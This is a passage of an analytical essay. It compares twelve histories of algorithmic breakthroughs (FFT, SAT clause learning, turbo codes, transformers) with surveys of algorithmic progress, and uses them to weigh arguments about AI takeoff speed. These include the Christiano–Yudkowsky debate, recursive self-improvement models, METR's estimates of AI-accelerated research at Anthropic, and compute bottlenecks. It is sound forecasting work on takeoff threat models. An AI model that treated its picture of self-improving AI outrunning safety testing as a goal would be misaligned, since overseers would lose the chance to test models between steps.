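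| Discrete logarithms (small characteristic) | new relation methods, 2013 | about 2000 | about 1,000× | after |
| SIKE | attack using Kani's theorem, 2022 | 2011 | 70× to 20,000× on small puzzles | after |
| Linear programming | simplex method, 1947 | 1940s | replaced hand calculation | with the need |
| Integer programming | Gomory's cuts, 1958 | 1960s | about 10× in one release, four decades later | before, then unused |
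| Fourier transforms | FFT, 1805 and again in 1965 | 1870s | 126× to 1,260× | before, then unused |
| Multiplying long numbers | Karatsuba, 1960, and FFT methods, 1971 | 1977 | small at first | before |
| Error-correcting codes | Gallager's codes, 1960, and turbo codes, 1993 | 1960s | 31% less power than NASA's standard | before, then unused |
| Language models | transformer, 2017 | by 2016 | about 30× | after |

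The SAT figures come from timings by João Marques-Silva, who co-invented the solver GRASP. Grace (2013) reproduces them in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. One formula took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a gain equal to 28 years of hardware progress. Another went from 40.7 seconds to 1.2, a gain equal to 10 years of hardware progress. Marques-Silva picked formulas that illustrated fast progress, and the hardware used for the timings is unclear, so typical users probably gained less.

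Judging by dates, Christiano's claim holds for seven of the twelve histories, including the two in which the idea and the need appeared at the same time. But four of those seven ideas then went unused while people needed them.

The dates also don't reliably predict the size of the jump. The number field sieve came 11 years after factoring became valuable but caused no jump. Gauss found the FFT decades before anyone built a machine for Fourier analysis, yet it caused one of the largest jumps in the table.

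### Why some ideas caused jumps

A better guide to the initial speedup is how far problems have grown past the crossover size, where the new method becomes faster, by the time people adopt it. Factoring teams switched to the number field sieve at about that size, so they gained little at first. The FFT is faster than direct calculation even on lists of only a few numbers, and by 1965 people had lists of thousands, so they gained a lot immediately.

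Alpha-beta pruning and the simplex method arrived when computers were new and problems were small. There were few established slower programs for them to replace, and their advantage grew as computers became more powerful.

The number field sieve, fast multiplication and null-move pruning in chess also became more valuable as inputs grew. With methods like these, users hardly notice whether the idea comes before or after the need, as long as it comes before the crossover, when inputs become large enough for the new method to beat the old one.

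Gomory's cuts, the FFT and Gallager's codes were already published when problems grew past the crossover. Clause learning probably fits this pattern, although someone still had to adapt the 1977 version to SAT.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes a similar pattern in technology generally. Lesser-known advances come before many of the famous ones, and the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. Korzekwa has not rigorously checked how widely this holds. For algorithms, whether the first version was useful depends on which version counts as the first. Gauss's FFT saved little work, but Cooley and Tukey's was useful immediately.

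The remaining cases are true jumps on problems people already valued: the attacks on SIKE and on discrete logarithms, and the transformer's smaller jump in efficiency. Go may belong with them, depending on how much sooner Monte Carlo tree search could have helped.

True jumps therefore make up a quarter of the table, or a third if Go is included. These fractions don't generalize to algorithms as a whole, because several of these problems are famous for their jumps.

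### Smooth curves and sudden steps

Two wider surveys seem to contradict each other. Grace (2013) surveyed SAT solving, board games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning, and found mostly incremental progress that was fairly smooth on a scale of years. Sherry and Thompson studied 113 families of algorithms and found that progress came in rare, large steps.

Grace estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, measured on a log scale. For example, if hardware made a program 1,000 times faster, algorithms made it another 32 to 1,000 times faster. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence".

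The range also leaves out some extremes. Grace quotes scientists who said that, between 1970 and 1995, hardware made simulations of simple magnetic materials a thousand times faster and algorithms made them a further ten million times faster. But the scientists were arguing for more simulation research and probably chose examples that showed progress.

Four of Grace's six areas also appear in the table of cases, so the survey is not an independent check on those cases. Steady progress can also end abruptly. When Grace wrote, Go programs had been improving for three decades by about one stone a year (a stone is the unit of handicap given to a weaker player), and three years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

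In Sherry and Thompson's data, just under half of the families barely improved, even on large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because a method whose running time grew exponentially gave way to one whose running time didn't. The typical rate depended heavily on input size:

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
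| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These annual rates are averages over uneven progress. If today's best algorithm takes a thousandth as many steps as the first one did 50 years ago, the rate is 1,000^(1/50) − 1, or about 15% a year. The rate would be the same whether the gain came from fifty small improvements or a single large one. Since the average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements, each one must usually have been large.

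Sherry and Thompson's method makes steps more or less inevitable, because they count an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grows more slowly. Three decades of refinements to the number field sieve would not count. Neither would the improved rule that made the dual simplex method nine times faster on an airline's problem, nor would clause learning, since solvers that use it still take exponential time on the worst formulas.

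In Grace's data, by contrast, a jump on a few positions or formulas can disappear, because a chess rating or an average solving time combines results from many. In 189 comparisons, each of a single SAT formula in successive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the average solving time fell by 35% in two years. But the individual results were spread almost evenly between no improvement and a time close to zero. Roughly one formula in ten must therefore have been solved at least ten times faster, while a few were solved more slowly.

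Both surveys can be right because they measure different things. Grace mostly tracked practical performance on tasks that often grew harder as computers improved. Sherry and Thompson compared theoretical guarantees at a fixed input size, regardless of what people were running at the time.

The maximum subarray problem shows how much the measured gain depends on the fixed problem size. The problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum, and geneticists are among those who use it. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took *n*³ steps, then found one that took *n*². The second method is a million times faster on a list of a million numbers, but at a million steps a second, the first would have needed over 30,000 years for that list. In an hour, the first could have handled about 1,500 numbers, and at that size the second was about 1,500 times faster.

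That still equals 21 years of hardware progress, but the problem was so new that hardly anyone can have been waiting for it. By 1982 Jay Kadane had a method that took only *n* steps, which couldn't be reduced further because any method has to read every number. This fits Christiano's view that researchers usually find a decent algorithm quickly.

Many of the algorithm families that barely improved may have had no room to improve. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, cite a finding that 64% of the surveyed algorithms already have the best possible growth rate. Li and colleagues, citing the same research group, give a figure of around half.

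Rome and colleagues studied how the memory algorithms need grows with problem size, and found that this growth rate had never improved in nearly 80% of 118 algorithm families. In 17% of families, programmers now have to choose between the fastest method and the one that needs the least memory. The fastest method's memory needs can limit thelengths of input it is used on. For example, a method that stores *n*² numbers fills 32 gigabytes at about 64,000 items, so it may run out of memory before its speed advantage becomes large.

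### When a small error is acceptable

Sherry and Thompson left out methods that give approximate answers. Li and colleagues studied such methods for 118 problems and found an even sharper split. Between 85 and 90% of the problems gained no noticeable speed from approximation, while several gained more than 1,000% a year, and very few fell in between.

One modest gain was in finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. For 1,000 points, a 1999 method that allows paths up to two links too long takes about a tenth as many steps as the usual exact method, ignoring constant factors. The enormous gains were on problems such as the travelling-salesman problem.

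Much of the split comes from including problems that approximation can't help. Sixty of the 118 problems had no approximate methods to collect, in some cases because the answer is yes or no. Another 30 had none that were relevant. For roughly half of the remaining 28, approximation gave a noticeable speedup.

Users also experienced less improvement than the largest gains suggest. A delivery company with a thousand stops never waited for an exact answer, because it could use a rule of thumb such as always driving to the nearest remaining stop. The approximation algorithm added a guarantee about how much longer the route could be than the shortest one. This is close to Christiano's exception for problems where an older method already worked well in practice.

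### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' study of technological trends, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), is the broadest attempt to count discontinuities. It found ten jumps of more than a century of progress. Of the 37 trends it examined, which include bridge spans, explosives and transatlantic travel, 32% had at least one such jump. On average, these jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress, or 16% on a log scale.

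Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a breakthrough that came late, in something people already valued. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. Grace thinks that by the time scientists understood such weapons were possible, it was already well worth developing them on a huge scale.

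Yet nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, so the size of the jump depends on what one measures. The gain from the first transatlantic telegraph also depended on the length of the message, much as an algorithm's gain depends on the size of its input. The telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, which was far faster than a ship for a short message but slower for one of more than about 1,400 words.

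Some jumps came when a technology passed a threshold that had kept it from being used. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one crossed nonstop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liners. Algorithms can have thresholds too, such as the memory that interior-point methods need, so a new method can already be well ahead of existing ones when it first becomes usable.

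These percentages are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, starting from around ninety suggestions. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, and includes a guess that closer study would confirm about four as large and robust.

In AI Impacts' data, large jumps accounted for 38% of progress in the trends that had at least one. If they accounted for the same share in 4 of 50 technologies and for none in the rest, they would make up about 3% of progress across all 50. With 12 of 50, the figure would be about 9%. This correction is rough, because the two counts are based on different definitions of technologies and jumps.

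The study also offers some support for Christiano's condition that people have to care about a problem. Features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, including smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for other measures. The steamship *Great Eastern* was enormous because one engineer thought a ship that size would be good, and it lost money for years. But Grace leaves open whether trends have fewer discontinuities when people work harder on them.

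Discontinuities in technological progress often coincided with a lasting change in the growth rate. The growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 trends, and in 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The FFT and turbo codes don't fit this pattern. Each achieved most of the possible improvement, leaving little room for further progress.

### How good is the 10% estimate?

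For the 10% estimate, Christiano's definition of a big jump depended on how many people were working on the problem, so the same step might count as a big jump in a crowded field but not in a small one.

Five of the problems have good enough records to calculate how much progress came from the largest single step:

| Problem and period | Largest step | Share of progress | Worth over ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
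| Fourier transforms, to 2023 | FFT | 96% | yes |
| Integer programming, 1991–2007 | one release of CPLEX | 22% | no |
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2021 | neural-network evaluation | 19–26% | no |
| Language models, 2014–2023 | transformer | 20% or more | probably not |
| Error-correcting codes, to 1993 | turbo codes | 7–18% | probably |

The largest step typically supplied about a fifth of the progress, twice Christiano's figure. But most of these steps were too small, compared with the earlier trend, to count as discontinuities. If we count only steps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, jumps supplied a little over 20% of progress on average, but less than 5% without the FFT.

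An algorithm's share of progress also depends on the period measured. Neural-network evaluation is a large part of Stockfish's progress over eight years, but it would be a small part of progress in computer chess since 1950, where alpha-beta pruning would contribute the most.

So 10% is a reasonable guess for the average share of progress that came from jumps at the sizes people were running, and the evidence doesn't justify a much more precise one. The average describes individual problems poorly, because most had little of their progress come from such jumps, while a few had nearly all of it come from a single jump.

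### What these samples leave out

Grace's 2013 survey recommends competitions over retrospective studies, and problems that people singled out early over those they picked after seeing progress. In its SAT data, solving times for repeated formulas in the competitions fell by about 19% a year, while times for Marques-Silva's hand-picked formulas fell by factors of 34 to 16,000 in two years. Some of this difference is real, because the competitions came a decade later, when progress had slowed. But anyone who knew only the hand-picked formulas would have expected far too much from the solvers of 2007.

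Long records of performance have a different bias, toward slow progress. In the 2021 discussion of chess engines, the commenter who challenged Christiano argued that "an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress". People tend to abandon a test after a breakthrough makes it easy. Chess is a partial exception, because engines can keep playing one another however strong they become.

Benchmarks also measure the largest improvements poorly. The solvers of 1994, 1996 and 1998 each had at least 3,000 seconds to solve one of Marques-Silva's formulas and failed, but in 2001 it took 2.9 seconds. The speedup was more than a thousandfold, but nobody can calculate it exactly because no earlier solver finished. Grace left such failures out when averaging the competition results. This keeps the averages from depending on the time limit, but it removes the cases in which a user would have seen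 the biggest change.

The hardest bias to correct arises because an algorithm can create demand for itself. Chip designers began turning their designs into SAT formulas on a large scale after clause learning had greatly improved solvers, and they probably wouldn't have done so with the old ones. Most of today's uses of the FFT didn't exist in 1965. If we say a problem became valuable when the algorithm for it came into wide use, we will nearly always find that the breakthrough came first, and Christiano's claim becomes true almost by definition.

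As with optimal binary search trees, a lack of users before a breakthrough doesn't show that nobody needed it. This matters most for the 14% of algorithm families that improved enormously.

An early breakthrough can also keep a need from appearing. If someone had found a fast factoring method in 1970, nobody would have built a business on RSA, and factoring would probably look like a minor problem that mathematicians solved before it mattered. This bias works against Christiano's view, because it removes early discoveries from the list of important breakthroughs.

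Evidence of earlier effort, such as Lord Kelvin's tide machine, helps with some of these difficulties. A fairer sample would start with the problems that companies and governments were spending money on in, say, 1960, and follow all of them, including those whose algorithms never improved.

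## What the record implies for AI takeoff

Christiano's claim about algorithms supports a larger argument that AI is unlikely to leap far beyond human ability in a single step:

1. People put a lot of effort into valuable problems.
2. With that much effort, they find the important ideas early.
3. Ideas found early bring only small gains at first.
4. AI is valuable, and a great many people work on it.
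5. So one idea is unlikely to take AI through much of takeoff.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that this version would already transform the economy. Christiano therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past growth in world output.

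In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that the size of a jump depends mainly on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a very big deal. He expected the first versions of useful AI systems to be weak, like the coding assistants of 2021, and to improve steadily. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

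### Why a leap in one part may not move the whole

Google DeepMind bases its safety planning on a similar argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) If the assumption is right, developers can test safety measures on each model before a much more capable one arrives.

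They argue that thousands of researchers divide AI into many subproblems, and that a large advance in one usually adds little to overall progress. Slow progress on some subproblems also limits the gains from progress on others. If a research project spends half its time writing code and half running experiments, making the coding 1,000 times faster would not quite double the project's speed, because the experiments would take as long as before.

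Other subproblems add up to a total, so a leap in one raises the total by a much smaller proportion. Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* describes a hypothetical economy with 100 equally important parts. If one part grew tenfold overnight, the total would rise by only 9%.

Averaging works less well when one part accounts for most of the total. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the world's computing, so a practical method that needed only a thousandth of the computation would affect nearly all of AI at once. The transformer also improved many tasks together, because researchers could use the same design for translation, conversation and programming.

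### The case for a jump

Yudkowsky doubts that a slightly worse AI would have only a slightly smaller effect. In the 2021 debate, he argued that an invention can share 95% of its successor's technology and have almost none of its impact. In 2013, he had proposed studying the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better AI gets when people or machines think about how to improve it.

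One of Yudkowsky's examples was a nuclear reactor. Suppose each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, the chain reaction has all but died out. If the figure is 1.001 instead, there are about 22,000 neutrons for every one at the start. The two reactors are almost identical, and an engineer could turn one into the other within an hour. Yudkowsky thinks AI could likewise go from mediocre to great at improving itself in only days or months.

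Yudkowsky also points to human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets groups share what they learn. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a brain produced abilities in a huge range of new areas, so such changes must exist. That is a fair point, but it leaves open whether AI developers will find one all at once or approach it through many partly general systems, as they have so far.

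If general intelligence depends on only a few insights, the last of them might make a very large difference. AI Impacts replies that discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things. The history of algorithms only partly supports this reply. The FFT and turbo codes were simple ideas that caused jumps, but Karatsuba's equally simple multiplication method didn't cause one.

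*Foom and Doom 1*, which argues that a few insights could be enough, says anyone who expects a smooth takeoff needs to identify a bottleneck that would take equally long to remove. One critic suggested computing power, estimating from AlphaZero's record in Go that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more computation. At the recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, that increase would take two and a half to four years. But there would be no such delay if companies already had 300 times more computing power than the new method needs. People who adopted the FFT in 1965 already had more computing power than it needed.

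Another objection is that chess and factoring are the wrong comparison, because a better factoring program only does the same task sooner, while a better AI can do tasks that no earlier AI could. Savings in computation are therefore weak evidence of how much an AI's abilities would grow, unless we convert those savings into years of AI progress.

The FFT cut the work by a factor of up to 1,260. A gain of that size in AI training would equal about five years' growth in training computation, or three years if algorithms also improve threefold a year. Because the field already moves so fast, that is well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. But three years of recent AI progress in one step would still be a shock, and it could be dangerous because safety researchers would have no chance to study the models in between.

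### Which steps hold up

The second step of Christiano's argument, that effort finds ideas early, is the weakest. In five of the twelve histories, the key idea came after the problem was valuable, and in another four, people had the idea but didn't use it. So a crowded field can miss a good method for ten or fifteen years.

In 2018 a commenter told Christiano that a strong precedent for a sudden takeoff would be an algorithm whose running time grew more slowly with problem size and that was also around 100 times faster on the problems people were already solving. Christiano replied that he knew of none with much economic impact, and that even one would change his view a bit. The FFT is such a case, because it needed only about 1/126 as many multiplications as even the shortcut statisticians were using. It still seems right to update only a bit, because outside cryptography most of the other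 histories contain nothing like it.

The third step, that early ideas bring small gains, holds when people switch to a new method around the problem size where it starts to beat the old one. The number field sieve started out worse than older factoring methods and overtook them gradually. In 2021 Christiano argued that faster-improving technologies usually follow this pattern.

Many people work on AI, as the fourth step requires, but most of them work on one approach. Shah and colleagues expect this to continue, because companies have invested in chips and skills that suit current methods, and because researchers have less reason to explore alternatives while those methods keep improving. They use this to argue for planning around the current approach, but Gallager's codes were neglected for three decades in the same way. Current models could already be far larger than the crossover size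 of an alternative that nobody has tested at scale. Shah and colleagues do note, however, that rising training costs make cheaper alternatives more attractive.

Language models have so far improved fairly smoothly on broad sets of tests. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers could predict average scores to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times more computation. Scores on single tasks jump more often, partly because of how people measure them. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the task about once in 1,000 tries. If it gets 90% of steps right, it will succeed 35% of the time, and at 99% it will succeed 90% of the time. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore produce a sharp rise in success at the whole task. The jump still matters, as Shah and colleagues admit, because users usually need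 the whole task done.

Some techniques have their own crossover size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, for example, helps only if the model is large enough, and the average benefit then grows smoothly with size. Shah and colleagues worry more that people outside the companies could discover a new way of using existing models that makes them much more capable. Everyone with access could then benefit immediately, before anyone had tested the models for dangerous new abilities.

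### Fast without a jump

A takeoff can be very fast without being discontinuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the points beside it. The researcher Tom Davidson estimates that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls growth like this "continuous, but fast".

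The usual reason to expect it is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research. Shah and colleagues describe the loop with a growth model from economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *c* a fixed amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, the research effort is *cA*, and

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *c*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Here *λ* measures how much additional effort speeds up research, *β* measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves, and *θ* is a constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. For example, if *λ* − *β* is 1, each doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. In the model, efficiency rises continuously, without jumps, and becomes infinite after two years. Real progress would reach some limit first.

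The ratio *λ*/*β* therefore matters a lot, and nobody knows it for AI. *Estimating Idea Production* puts it at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. A ratio below 1 means progress would slow without more computing power or people, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a ratio above 1. For computer vision, SAT solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning, the median estimate is above 1, but there is again too much uncertainty to be sure the ratio is above 1.

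Christiano also expects a feedback loop. In 2021 he suggested that AI might double the speed of AI research, double it again six months later and again three months after that. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how the loop begins. He argued that AI will overtake human researchers when the two are contributing about equally, so the first doubling should take about a year rather than weeks. AI Impacts is more sceptical, because feedback loops are common and very few grow enough to dominate everything else.

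The twelve histories are evidence about how far a single idea can move a field when people do the searching. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly ideas will come when AI does the searching, and they can't settle that question. This is because using a better SAT solver doesn't produce an even better one, and nobody used the FFT to find a comparable breakthrough.

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano compared forecasts of whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano at first gave it less than 4%. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. This result counts in Yudkowsky's favour on the speed of progress, but it isn't evidence of a sudden jump in capabilities.

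### When AI does the searching

AI already does some of the search for better algorithms. The algorithms it found in autumn 2026 for 3-SAT, matrix multiplication and Fourier transforms are faster only on inputs far larger than any that arise in practice. Most of the usable gains came from engineering, such as the GPU code that cut the cost of sieving RSA-260 about tenfold. The attack on HAWK was a new idea with a large effect at realistic sizes, but nobody depended on HAWK.

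AI may also shorten the time good ideas go unused, because AI agents can read widely and test unpopular methods with little effort. They might quickly use up today's backlog of ideas, which could look like a jump in progress, and then keep a new backlog from forming.

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers that figure very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. A hiring spree,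 new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but would not explain why it has lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.)

A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend. This is a large acceleration but far short of a ten-year discontinuity. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate. Including the company's unreleased models makes a lasting change of rate much more convincing. On this evidence, AI progress is getting faster without a sudden jump.

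The estimate should be treated with caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public report. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that AI made them up to 12 times faster. METR gives these guesses very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. This gap between individual and company-wide speedups would be expected if the subproblems of AI research limit one another.

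METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* reported in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't slowed by November 20, when METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, also tenfold a year. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI links the speed-up in several measures to the first reasoning models in 2024, and suspects that it is weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Estimates for individual models are also very rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model.

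Real work is harder for AI than these tests. METR's November report gives the best public models a time horizon of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. That same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The tasks that AI completed about half the time were therefore about nine times as long in METR's tests as in OpenAI's research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The gap is real, but OpenAI's estimated completion rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, when it was 23%.

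Anthropic estimated in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is weaker evidence than METR's.

Google DeepMind's experience seems to have been different. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, it reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the company attributed its newest model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its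 recent gains. He may have meant that AI now does much of the work, which could be true even if progress is no faster than before. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it gives measurements.

### Could computing power hold it back?

AI systems that do research can multiply quickly because software is easy to copy, but the computing power for their experiments can't grow as fast. How much this limits progress depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

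Suppose a company has 1,000 times as much research labour and the same computing power. If research speed is the geometric mean of the two, it rises about 32-fold. If it is the harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to the scarcer input, it slightly less than doubles. The growth model that Shah and colleagues use leaves out experiments, and they warn that this makes it overestimate growth.

Scale-dependent improvements strengthen the case for a compute bottleneck in two ways. First, they are worth little to anyone with a small computing budget. According to the fitted curves for language models, a transformer has no advantage over an LSTM at around 10¹³ operations, so a million AI researchers limited to that budget would have gained nothing by inventing the transformer. A software-only acceleration, in which algorithms improve while computing power stays fixed, can't benefit from an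 idea that helps only with more computing power than is available.

The second is that small experiments can mislead. Some methods made a 50-million-parameter model less efficient but did almost no harm to one twice the size. Suppose a reliable test of an idea takes a tenth of the computation used in a company's largest training run, and the company can spare as much computation for tests each year as that run used. It can then test ten ideas a year, however many AI researchers it has.

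The main reply is that researchers rarely need to test every idea at full size. They can train a series of small models and see whether an idea's advantage grows with size, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. Automated researchers could also choose better experiments, catch mistakes before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early. Companies also have far more computing power now than when they rejected many older ideas. Some of those ideas may work at today's scale, in which case an automated search could find large gains without new chips.

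In practice, computing power is also growing. If the amount used in the largest training runs keeps increasing about fourfold a year, improvements that depend on scale will keep gaining value while AI looks for new ones. A computing bottleneck would then limit how far progress can outrun growth in computing power, but it wouldn't stop progress.

METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Computing power kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so we can't tell from the measured speed-up how fast AI research would go without that growth. A direct test would be to give AI researchers a fixed computing budget for a year and measure whether their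 progress sped up or slowed down.
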